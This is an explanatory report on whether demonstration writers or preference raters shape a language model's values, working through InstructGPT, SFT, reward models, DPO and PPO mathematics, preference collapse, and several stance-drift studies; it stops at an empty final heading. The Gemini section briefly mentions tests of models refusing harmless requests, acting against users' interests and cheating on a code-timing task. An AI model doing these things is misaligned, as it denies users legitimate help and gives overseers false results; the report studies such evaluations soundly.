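# Whose values enter a language model: the people who write example answers and the people who rate answers

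## The two jobs: writing answers and rating answers

A large language model is a program that produces text a small piece at a time. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of this further training has relied on two kinds of human work. Demonstration writers, or "writers", write example answers, called demonstrations, for the model to imitate. Preference raters, or "raters", read answers that a model has produced and judge which is better. Each judgment is called a comparison.

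Both jobs can carry values into a model. Nobody can look up the right answer to "Should we stop immigration?", so a model's reply depends on text that people wrote and choices that people made. Knowing at which training stage a model acquires its positions doesn't tell us whose positions that stage's data contain, because a stage can have a large effect on a model's values no matter who supplied the data.

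The classic case is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI presented in March 2022, some months before ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explained how they trained it in three steps, with one team of about 40 contractors both writing and rating. It is history by now, and developers have since added stages and handed much of the writing to other models. But the three steps survive inside newer recipes, and the InstructGPT team published details that many developers keep to themselves, including how many prompts each step used and where they came from. (A prompt is the text a user gives the model.)

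### What a pretrained model does

Before either job begins, developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. This is called pretraining, and it produces a pretrained or "base" model.

A base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer anyone. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since one quiz question often follows another. Ouyang and colleagues saw much the same in GPT-3, the base model underneath InstructGPT. When they asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced a few assignments for other stories instead.

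A base model is trained on text by people who disagree about many things. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a developer may want a model to know about a misconception that half the population holds, but not to assert it half the time. Values raise a similar problem, but there may be no agreed correct version to select. A base model can continue a speech for open borders or a speech against them, and later training makes some of these continuations more likely and others less likely.

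### Value, stance and model character

We need a definition of "value" that we can measure. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's values as the positions behind its replies to prompts that ask for a judgment of what ought to be. One such prompt is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", whereas "What is the current immigration rate?" is a factual question.

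Nobody can observe an underlying position directly, so Bhatia and colleagues measure stances. A stance is the position that one answer takes on a topic: support, neutral or oppose. The direction refers to the topic and can be the reverse of the answer's first word, so that "Yes, we should stop all immigration" counts as opposing immigration. The model's value on a topic $T$ is then the average over many questions and many sampled answers:

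$$v(T) = (\bar p_{\text{support}},\ \bar p_{\text{neutral}},\ \bar p_{\text{oppose}})$$

A model whose answers on immigration average 0.70 support, 0.25 neutral and 0.05 oppose has, on this definition, a pro-immigration value.

This measure is workable but rather crude. Two answers that support immigration get the same score even if one is based on concern for refugees and the other on economic growth. The "neutral" label also obscures the fact that declining to take sides on abortion is itself a choice, one that many people on both sides would object to. Bhatia and colleagues also leave pretraining out of their study, though they acknowledge that some values may enter there.

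Model character is the broader term for the stable stances, tone and habits that a model shows across conversations. Lambert's textbook illustrates the difference tone makes with two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells the user to practice, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other first acknowledges the stress, then suggests one quick run-through and a rest. The replies give nearly the same practical advice and neither takes a stance on anything contested, yet most people would say they came from different characters.

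In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward, "value" means a numerical estimate of the reward still to come. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, complain that using the word in both this sense and the moral one confuses the literature. This report uses "value" only in the moral sense and calls the numbers "rewards."

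### Demonstrations and supervised fine-tuning

In the first step, writers receive prompts and compose the answers that a good assistant would give. Developers then continue training the base model on these pairs of prompt and answer. This is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$, training minimizes

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

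Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, produces the answer $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset. Minimizing this loss makes the writers' answers as probable as possible, token by token. If the model gave the writer's next token a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.7 to the loss. A token given a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6, and so has a much stronger effect on the parameters. The formula is the same as in pretraining, except that developers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to produce answers, not prompts.

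Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observed in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a forerunner of InstructGPT, that the loss used to train a model to imitate written examples does not distinguish between an invented fact and an unexpected choice of synonym. It also pushes the model to imitate every example, including the sloppy ones, and to imitate a writer's offhand opinion as much as the rest of the sentence.

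Contractors had to write 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in InstructGPT's SFT training set because hardly anyone was sending instructions to GPT-3 yet. These prompts were less varied than the number suggests, since the researchers often built several training examples from one instruction by changing the sample cases that went with it. The demonstrations were also short, with a median length of 18 tokens (perhaps a dozen words) for prompts from contractors and 39 for prompts from customers. That is enough for a label or a one-line reply, but leaves little room to argue a moral position.

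### Comparisons and the reward model

In the second step, the SFT model answers each prompt several times and raters rank the answers. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,207 prompts yielded several times that many comparisons. The comparisons exclude pairs that a rater marked as tied.

These comparisons train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It gives the chance that a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$:

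$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a chance of about 73 percent, and a lead of 3 about 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the other answer.

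The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes no probability. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Ouyang and colleagues could set it so that the writers' demonstrations scored 0 on average. A positive reward then meant, roughly, "better than what our writers produce". They also used the reward model to decide which version of the SFT model to keep, so from early on the raters' judgments helped select the model that was supposed to reflect the writers' work.

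A comparison records which answer a rater preferred but not why. The rater may have found it clearer, or kinder, or closer to their own politics. Lambert notes that the preferred answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and all of them may be wrong. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick describe the reward model as a target for optimization rather than an accurate picture of human values. That seems right, since the model predicts which of several texts a particular group of people, working under particular instructions, would pick.

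### Preference optimization

The third step needs prompts and no further human judgments. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The general name for training toward what comparisons favor is preference optimization. InstructGPT used an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) on 31,144 prompts, all from customers. The objective is

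$$\max_{\theta}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{x,\ y \sim \pi_\theta}\, r(x,y)\ -\ \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Training maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model that SFT produced. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model has moved. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the model from collapsing onto one type of answer and keeps its output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

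The penalty has a consequence for values that is easiest to see in the exact solution of the objective, which Rafailov and colleagues write out:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal final model is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. The writers' influence therefore remains in the third step as one of the two factors in the product. The strength of the reward factor depends on $\beta$. InstructGPT used a $\beta$ of 0.02, at which a lead of only 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds between two answers by about 150. In theory, then, the raters could overturn nearly any preference of the SFT model, as long as the SFT model gave the favored answer some probability. An actual training run may not get that far, because it learns only from answers it has sampled, and an answer that is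 almost never sampled is almost never rewarded.

The training objective for most versions of InstructGPT had a third term, which rewarded the model for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues added it because the models had become worse at some standard language tests.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. DPO uses the comparisons directly to raise the probability of preferred answers compared with rejected ones, relative to the reference model.

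The procedure worked well enough to become standard. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85 percent of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

Later recipes use more data, and less of it comes from people. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, which used about a million SFT examples, most of them from other models, and about a million preference pairs. It ended with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. By 2026 several developers were training a set of specialist models and then using them to train a single final model. These pipelines still use demonstrations and comparisons, but they often no longer come from people.

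### Authors and selectors

A writer starts from an empty page and can put anything into an answer. A rater can only choose among the answers shown. This is the basic asymmetry between the jobs, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave it a mathematical form. They had robots in mind, but the idea carries over. Treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options $C$, in which a person picks option $c$ with probability

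$$P(c) = \frac{e^{k\,r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{k\,r(c')}}$$

where $k$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. For a comparison, $C$ contains the two things on display, and with $k = 1$ the formula is Bradley-Terry again. For a demonstration, $C$ contains everything the person could have done.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to get past a rug to a goal. In one case, a person chooses between two routes to the goal, one across the rug and one around it. If the person picks the route around, the robot learns to avoid rugs but learns nothing about the goal, because both routes reach it. In the other case, the person demonstrates a route that goes around the rug and ends at the goal. Since the person could have stopped anywhere, the robot can infer that the goal matters too.

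On contested questions, raters can favor a view only if some of the answers they see express it. Suppose a model produces four answers to a question about abortion and all four decline to take a side. A rater can order them by clarity, length or warmth, but no ordering expresses support or opposition. A writer with the same prompt could have argued either way. This limit applied to InstructGPT because most of the answers its raters saw came from SFT models, which were trained on the writers' answers, so the writers had partly determined what the raters could choose from.

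Jeon and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this argument. Nobody observes which options a demonstrator considered, so an inference that relies on them can be wrong. A contractor who types a dozen words and moves to the next task has not considered and rejected every other possible answer. Demonstrations can hold more information about values than comparisons do, but whether they do in practice depends on how much thought the demonstrator put into them.

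Rating answers has some advantages over writing them. Each comparison gives the model a worse answer to move away from, while demonstrations give it only answers to copy. Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Raters can also recognize an answer that is better than anything the writers wrote. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using the posters' own summaries as demonstrations. Raters preferred the summaries of a small model trained on comparisons to the posters' summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger that had only imitated the posters. Some of the advantage came from length, since the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, but a good part of it remained after correcting for length.

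### Whose preferences entered InstructGPT

The three datasets came from different places:

| Training data | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | Human work on each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written demonstration |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | None |

Writers mostly answered questions that the contractors had invented, while raters mostly judged answers to questions that customers had asked. This probably explains why contractors marked 0.9 percent of the SFT training prompts as sensitive, compared with 6.9 percent of the reward model's. If those shares held across the full datasets, the writers dealt with something like 115 sensitive prompts and the raters with about 2,300. Requests for a moral judgment were also less common in the SFT prompts, at 0.3 percent compared with 1.1 percent.

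So writers saw contested topics less often than raters did, though the evidence is patchy. Requests for opinionated content were slightly more common in the writers' (SFT) data than in the raters', at 8.6 percent against 7.7 percent. The labels changed during the project, and not every prompt received every label. "Sensitive" is also a broad word, and when OpenAI screened its contractors, it used the word for toxic, sexual and violent material as well as political material.

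In a section headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues list the groups whose preferences shaped their model. The first is the labelers, their word for the contractors, most of whom were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The second is the researchers themselves, who wrote the guidelines on what counts as a good answer and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. The researchers' preferences, and by proxy OpenAI's, reached the model through the contractors. The third is OpenAI's customers, who supplied most of the prompts and so determined which tasks the model practiced. These customers were not representative of people in general, since for most of the project OpenAI picked them from a waiting list whose first members were its own employees. The researchers claimed only that the method can fit a model to a specific group of people for a specific purpose,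 not that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

InstructGPT's habit of hedging suggests how a preference might pass from raters to the finished model. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this came from their own guidelines, which told raters to reward epistemic humility. Raters may then have favored answers that hedged, and the reward model would have picked up the pattern. The researchers ran no experiment to confirm this guess.

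The guess would be hard to confirm from InstructGPT alone. The same team wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons under the same researchers, and the published list of influences groups both jobs under one heading. If the model hedges or leans one way on a political question, the cause might be the writing, the rating or the base model. Telling them apart requires holding the data from one job fixed while changing the data from the other.

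## What a written answer and a rating can each change

A hypothetical case can keep everything else fixed. Suppose a contested question has two possible stances, A and B, and the answers on each side are equally clear, polite and long, so that only the stance differs. Suppose also that 70 percent of writers would argue for A, and 70 percent of raters would pick the answer that argues for A. Writers and raters then have the same opinions to pass on, so any difference in the finished model comes from the training.

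### One question, two stances

In SFT, 70 of every 100 demonstrations take stance A. If the model gives A with probability $q$, its average loss is

$$-0.7\ln q \;-\; 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

This loss is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where it is about 0.61. A model that gave A 99 percent of the time would have a loss of about 1.39, because each demonstration for B would then add 4.6. With enough data and a model flexible enough to reach the lowest loss, SFT therefore yields A 70 percent of the time and B, the minority's answer, 30 percent of the time.

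Ratings take a longer route. The reward model sees that A beats B in 70 percent of comparisons, and under the Bradley-Terry formula it can match that figure only if A's reward exceeds B's by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. So far the minority has lost nothing, since a gap of 0.85 is just another way to write 70/30. The change comes with preference optimization, whose exact solution multiplies the reference model's odds by a power of the raters' odds:

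$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the general form of this result, which holds both for training against a reward model and for DPO. The outcome depends heavily on $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for leaving the reference model, and on how often the reference model took stance A to begin with:

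| Share of A before preference optimization | Share of A after, with β = 1 | Share of A after, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 32% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, the final model reproduces the raters' split. If the writers' examples have already led the reference model to give A a 70 percent probability, and the raters also prefer A 70/30, the final model gives A 84 percent. If the raters instead prefer B 70/30, the two preferences cancel and the final model gives each answer 50 percent.

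A $\beta$ of 0.1 is a common choice for DPO, and at that value the raters' preference prevails almost regardless of what the writers did. If writers favor A by 70 to 30 and raters then favor B by 70 to 30, A ends up with about 0.05 percent of the answers. The exception is a stance that is very rare before rating. Raters who favor such a stance by 70 to 30 would raise it from one answer in ten thousand to only about a third of answers.

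If an answer's starting probability is zero, the formula leaves it at zero, however large the multiplier. DPO has a similar limitation because its implied reward divides by the reference model's probability. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that this reward is undefined where that probability is zero and unreliable where it is small. When training relies on sampled answers, a probability of one in a trillion is effectively zero, because the answer will almost never be sampled.

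### How a majority grows

The exponent $1/\beta$ turns a majority into near-unanimity. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) considers the extreme case, in which 51 percent of raters prefer one answer, 49 percent prefer the other, and there is no penalty. The reward model gives the first answer a slightly higher reward. Because training then only maximizes reward, the optimal model always gives that answer and never the one that 49 percent of raters preferred. This is usually called preference collapse.

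With a penalty, the collapse is only partial. At $\beta = 0.1$, the model gives the answer preferred by the 51 percent majority about 60 percent of the time, and at InstructGPT's 0.02, about 88 percent of the time. In both cases the reward model correctly records a near-tie, and the optimization exaggerates the majority's small lead.

Whether this is a fault depends on the question. If 70 percent of raters spot the right answer to a sum, a model that always gives that answer is better than one that copies the raters' error rate. But if 70 percent favor one side on abortion, that doesn't justify a model that always takes that side. The formula can't distinguish the two cases because its only input is the share of raters who prefer each answer. *Diverse Preference Learning* adds a more ordinary case, the choice between two synonyms, where the variation among people is harmless and worth keeping.

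SFT has no such exponent, so in theory a minority view among writers is better preserved than one among raters. But this holds only if the service samples answers in proportion to their probabilities. A service that always returned the model's most probable answer would give every user stance A, even after perfect SFT on a 70/30 split.

The account above assumes that training reaches the optimum with perfect data. In practice, training stops early, and comparisons seldom include two opposed stances. Three sets of experiments show how much these differences matter.

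### What SFT did to stances

Bhatia and colleagues tracked the stances of four base models through training, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They drew their test questions from 8,100 prompts that people born or living in 75 countries wrote for an earlier project. They removed the factual prompts and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty, for a total of 550. At regular points in training, each model answered every question five times, and OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled the stance of each answer. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 labels and agreed with 92 percent.

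The SFT data came from two public datasets, neither of which was meant to teach a model opinions. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a version of ChatGPT, and filtering it for English left about 256,000 training examples. Alpaca has about 47,000 examples, mainly of practical tasks.

Training on example answers from either WildChat or Alpaca changed how the smaller Llama model answered questions about immigration. After training on WildChat, the model gave neutral answers 38 percentage points more often than before, and the share of neutral answers came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of training steps. After training on Alpaca, the same base model gave neutral answers only 1 point more often and supportive answers 15 points more often. These shifts match the stances in the datasets. Among the examples that touched on the test topics, 72 percent of those in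 WildChat were neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

This is roughly what the worked example predicts for SFT. But when Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the "neutral" WildChat examples, they found that 62 percent were refusals of some kind and only 38 percent engaged with both sides. Much of what the model learned, then, was to decline to answer, and it applied this to immigration.

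### Comparisons with a small value gap

The researchers then trained these SFT models further on about 61,000 pairs from each of two widely used comparison datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They tried three methods: PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO (simple preference optimization) resembles DPO but has no reference model, and it changes the model less once the preferred answer leads the rejected one by a set margin.

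Training on UltraFeedback moved the stances much less than in the worked example. On abortion, no method shifted the share of any stance by more than 13 points. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as minimal throughout, which overstates their case a little, since SimPO raised support for immigration by 18 points, slightly more than SFT on Alpaca had, and support for climate action by 27.

Their explanation for the weak effect is the value gap, meaning how far the preferred and rejected answers in a pair differ in stance. They measure it as the distance between the two answers' stance probabilities:

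$$\text{gap}(y_w, y_l) = \sqrt{\sum_{s} \big(p(s \mid y_w) - p(s \mid y_l)\big)^2}$$

where $s$ runs over support, neutral and oppose. If the preferred answer clearly supports immigration and the rejected one clearly opposes it, the gap is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, which is the maximum. If the preferred answer has probabilities of 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05 and the rejected one 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, the gap is about 0.07.

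In most pairs in both datasets, the two answers differed in length, tone or style but took much the same position. Raters who favor stance A by 70 to 30 can't express that preference when both answers argue for A.

Even a small value gap could affect a model's values. If raters consistently prefer warm, encouraging answers, and those answers also happen to express support, training on style could shift the model's stance too. This may have happened with climate action, though Bhatia and colleagues didn't test it.

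### Comparisons with a wide value gap

To find out whether the data or the algorithms were responsible, the researchers built comparisons between answers that differed widely in stance. They gathered prompts related to the 11 topics from the two public datasets and had a large Qwen model answer each one twice, once in favor of the position and once against it, which produced 9,453 pairs. In one version of the dataset the supportive answer was always preferred, and in the other the opposing answer was.

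The results for the smaller Llama model trained on WildChat show how much the method mattered. Figures are changes in percentage points in the share of answers that took the preferred stance:

| Topic | Preferred stance | DPO | SimPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | +53 | +15 | 0 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +46 | +2 | +8 |
| Abortion | Support | +84 | +43 | −1 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +90 | 0 | +1 |
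| Climate action | Support | +44 | +24 | +5 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +57 | +2 | +4 |

The DPO column shows that comparisons can change a model's stances after SFT, by a lot and in either direction, provided the paired answers differ in stance. On abortion, a model that had mostly stayed neutral expressed opposition in nearly all its answers after DPO.

The other two columns are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's weak effect to the penalty for leaving the SFT model, and a smaller penalty did allow more movement in their tests. But the penalty can't fully explain the weak effect. They used a $\beta$ of 0.05, at which even a 70/30 split among raters would multiply the odds of the favored stance by about 23 million. In their data every pair favored the same stance, so the ideal reward gap has no upper limit, and in theory PPO should have moved the model completely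 to that stance.

One likely reason it didn't is the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model. The DPO runs used a rate 20 times higher than the PPO and SimPO runs. Each rate follows common practice for its method, so the comparison fairly shows what developers would get. But it can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the learning rate, and the gap between DPO and SimPO in particular might be much smaller at equal rates.

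The other likely reason is that the two methods train on answers from different models. DPO trains directly on the pairs, which another model wrote, so it can make an argument against abortion more likely even if the Llama model would hardly ever have produced it. PPO trains on the Llama model's own answers. After training on WildChat, these were mostly neutral, so a reward model trained on arguments for and against abortion would have had little to reward.

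The results for Alpaca-trained models fit this account. Those models expressed support or opposition more often, and PPO changed their stances substantially. When opposition was the preferred stance, opposition to progressive economic and social policies rose by 54 points and opposition to immigration by 37. PPO raised opposition more than DPO did on eight of the eleven topics. The paper's main text says that PPO largely preserves what SFT taught and doesn't discuss these results. However, the paper prints exactly the same changes for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, which is presumably a copying error. If so, the figures can belong to only one of the two models.

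So the finding that SFT sets a model's values and preference optimization rarely changes them applies to common datasets and settings, and may not hold for others.

### Eleven mixtures of opinion

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closer to the worked example by directly controlling the split of opinion. They started from OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions with answers broken down by social group, and kept questions on which two groups had different majority answers. The pairs were Democrats versus Republicans, people with more versus less education, and evangelical Protestants versus everyone else.

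For each pair of groups, they built eleven training sets, raising the share of examples that gave the first group's majority answer from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10 points. All eleven sets used the same prompts. Each question appeared in 25 rewordings, which made 2,500 examples for the political parties. They left half of the original questions out of training to see whether any lean would carry over to those questions.

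The researchers trained three base models along five paths, all beginning with SFT. One path stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a relative of PPO that samples several answers to a prompt, here eight, and reinforces those that earn more reward than the average for that prompt. An answer earned a reward if it matched the answer of the group selected from the mixture for that prompt.

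The main measure is an agreement score, which is the share of the model's answers that match the first group's majority, among the questions where the answer matches one of the two groups' majorities. For one Llama model after SFT, 60 percent of the training examples were Democratic and the agreement score with Democrats was 72 percent, so the model amplified the imbalance by 12 points.

On questions covered in training, the models usually leaned toward the better-represented group by more than the training mixture did. This amplification averaged 13 to 17 points after SFT alone, depending on the model and the pair of groups, and 14 to 18 points after SFT followed by DPO. It was smallest, at 0 to 8 points, when training ended with DPO and then GRPO. On questions left out of training, the models still leaned toward the better-represented group, but usually by less than the training mixture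 did.

Amplification under SFT seems to contradict the worked example, in which the writers' minority keeps its share, mostly because of how Liu and colleagues measured it. They recorded only the model's most probable option. A model that had learned a 70/30 split perfectly on every question would always rank the majority's option first and so score 100 percent. Averaged over the mixtures they used, a model that learned each split perfectly would show 25 points of amplification, more than the researchers found.

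The researchers were aware of the problem and repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities. Amplification shrank for every path, most of all for SFT, but on average it remained. This second score is also imperfect, because it measures which group's distribution of answers the model is nearer to, and the groups were often close together. Suppose 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans choose an option, and the model, trained on a 70/30 mixture, chooses it 70 percent of the time. The model has copied its training data exactly, yet the score puts it entirely on the Democratic side.

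The models' confidence is a better clue. After SFT on an evenly mixed set, they spread their probability over the options, with a confidence below 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. After SFT and then DPO on the same even mixture, confidence was about 0.7. The models now strongly favored one side or the other on each question, even though the data as a whole favored neither.

The exponent may explain this too. If the even split was random, some questions would have had 15 of their 25 rewordings labeled one way and 10 the other. At the $\beta$ of 0.1 that Liu and colleagues used for DPO, that imbalance is enough to move an undecided model to 98 percent for the majority label. The evidence therefore agrees reasonably well with the theory that SFT mostly reproduces a division of opinion and DPO sharpens it. But anyone who looks only at the top answer will see a sharpened majority in both cases.

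### Numbers in place of opinions

A more serious problem with the study is that the models, which answered by giving the number of an option, had largely learned which number to give. When the researchers kept the questions but listed the options in reverse order, the effect of the training mixture mostly reversed too, so more Democratic examples now produced more Republican answers. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, considerably on the paths that went beyond SFT.

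Three ordinary chat models without this training were also sensitive to the order of the options, so the weakness isn't unique to the experiment. But this sensitivity means that the term "value preference" overstates much of what the study measured, and that some of the apparent carry-over to new questions could be a habit of picking high or low numbers.

This matters less for testing the arithmetic of training, because the formulas apply to any two competing answers, whether they are arguments about immigration or the digits 1 and 4. The study is best read as evidence of how each method shifts a model's choices, and as weaker evidence of how it shifts a model's convictions.

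### Undoing an earlier lean

On that reading, the most useful experiments are Liu and colleagues' attempts to remove a political lean that earlier training had produced. They used SFT to train eleven Llama models on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers, so that some sided with Republicans on every question and others with Democrats on nearly all. They then trained each model again.

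A second round of SFT brought all eleven models to an even balance, each with a new training set that was between 40 and 60 percent Democratic. A model's earlier lean had almost no effect on the mixture it required.

By contrast, DPO on an evenly mixed set left the models about where they had been. The formula implies this, since a 50/50 split creates no reward gap and so leaves the reference model unchanged. A model first trained on purely Republican answers still leaned Republican after DPO on a set that was 60 percent Democratic, was roughly balanced at 70 percent, and leaned Democratic from 80 percent up. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the formula puts the balance point at 70 percent if the original model gave the Democratic option a probability of about 1 in 4,800. That is plausible for a model trained only on Republican answers, though a real training run may not reach the optimum.

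GRPO couldn't change that model's position at all. Even when the reward went to the Democratic answer every time, the model continued to side with Republicans, because it never produced a Democratic answer to reward. As in the bottom row of the worked example, if all eight sampled answers are Republican, all eight get no reward, none is better than the group's average, and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. The penalty for leaving the reference model can't have held the model in place, because Liu and colleagues had set it to zero.

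Even when DPO did reverse a model's political lean, the reversal was easier to undo than one made by a second round of SFT. The researchers removed half of the change that the last training stage had made to the finished models' parameters. In a Republican-leaning model that DPO had turned Democratic, 94 percent of the Democratic answers reverted to the Republican ones, compared with 38 percent when a second round of SFT had made the change. In the opposite direction, the figures were 59 percent for DPO and 39 percent for SFT. Two models can therefore give the same answers but differ in how easily a later developer or round of training could bring the old ones back.

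Adding more ordinary material to the SFT data didn't remove a lean either. When the researchers mixed in up to five general-knowledge questions for every opinion question, amplification fell slightly and then stayed about the same. Having the model write out its reasoning before it chose an option did reduce amplification, and the agreement scores then followed the training mixture fairly closely.

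Some of the lean also passed to other models. Liu and colleagues had their trained models answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard test sets, covering grade-school mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, and used the answers to train smaller models, a process called distillation. None of the questions called for an opinion. Even so, the small models whose teachers leaned one way ended up, on average, 1 to 6 points apart from those whose teachers leaned the other way. This was a small fraction of the 63-point gap between the teachers on the covered questions. The lean also passed through the answers to the mathematics problems, which were free text with no options to number.

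### Gemini before and after reinforcement learning

Both of these studies used small models and public data. Evidence from a commercial system is rare, so a short 2026 Google DeepMind post by Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy and colleagues, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, is valuable despite its lack of detail. The team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using Gemini's own SFT data. They then compared the results with the production versions, which had also gone through later stages, including reinforcement learning.

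The tests covered safety more than politics. The researchers posed dilemmas in which a model could act against its instructions or its users' interests, and measured how often the models refused harmless requests or complied with harmful ones. They also gave the models a programming task in which they could cheat on the timing of their code, and ran them on 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users. The SFT-only models and the production models scored very similarly on nearly all of these tests. The researchers hadn't expected this, and now see SFT as a good place to intervene.

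The post doesn't claim that the result holds for other companies' models, and it notes that the result may change in later versions of Gemini. It attributes the result to pretraining and SFT combined, but gives no scores for the pretrained models alone. One reader asked how much each contributed, which the published comparison doesn't show.

Another reader reasonably objected that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may just not have been very good. If a stage changes little, the stage may be incapable of changing more, or its data may have provided little signal for change. Bhatia and colleagues found that the second explanation was right for UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, since comparisons with a wider value gap had a large effect. Nobody outside Google can say whether the same is true of Gemini.

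### Who wrote the answers

These experiments don't show that the people who write demonstrations shape a model's values more than the people who rate answers do, because they include almost no demonstration writers. Nobody in them wrote the answer a good assistant should give to a question about abortion. GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, wrote the WildChat answers. Another OpenAI model produced the Alpaca examples from 175 that people had written. Liu and colleagues built their training data from majority survey answers, which a language model reworded.

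These results measure how much a training stage can change a model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has a strong effect. It works quickly, it can introduce an answer that the model would never have given, and it easily overrides earlier training. A developer could use it to pass on the views of a hired writer, a survey respondent or an older chatbot.

The older chatbot's answers may also reflect raters' preferences, because OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 partly on human comparisons. If raters had rewarded it for declining to take sides, an experiment could attribute to SFT a neutral stance that Llama learned from WildChat but that originally came from ratings. The same may be true of Gemini, since the Google DeepMind team later traced some of its odd habits largely to the model that had written its SFT answers.

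The evidence on raters has the same limitation. A Qwen model wrote both answers in every wide-gap pair, and the researchers assigned the preferences by rule, so the 90-point swing on abortion shows the effect of DPO when raters are unanimous, which human raters seldom are. Researchers have, however, fine-tuned models on the ratings of different social groups. In a matching experiment for writers, people with known and differing views would answer the same contested prompts, at similar length and under the same guidelines, and researchers would then train a separate model on each group's answers.

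## Choosing the writers

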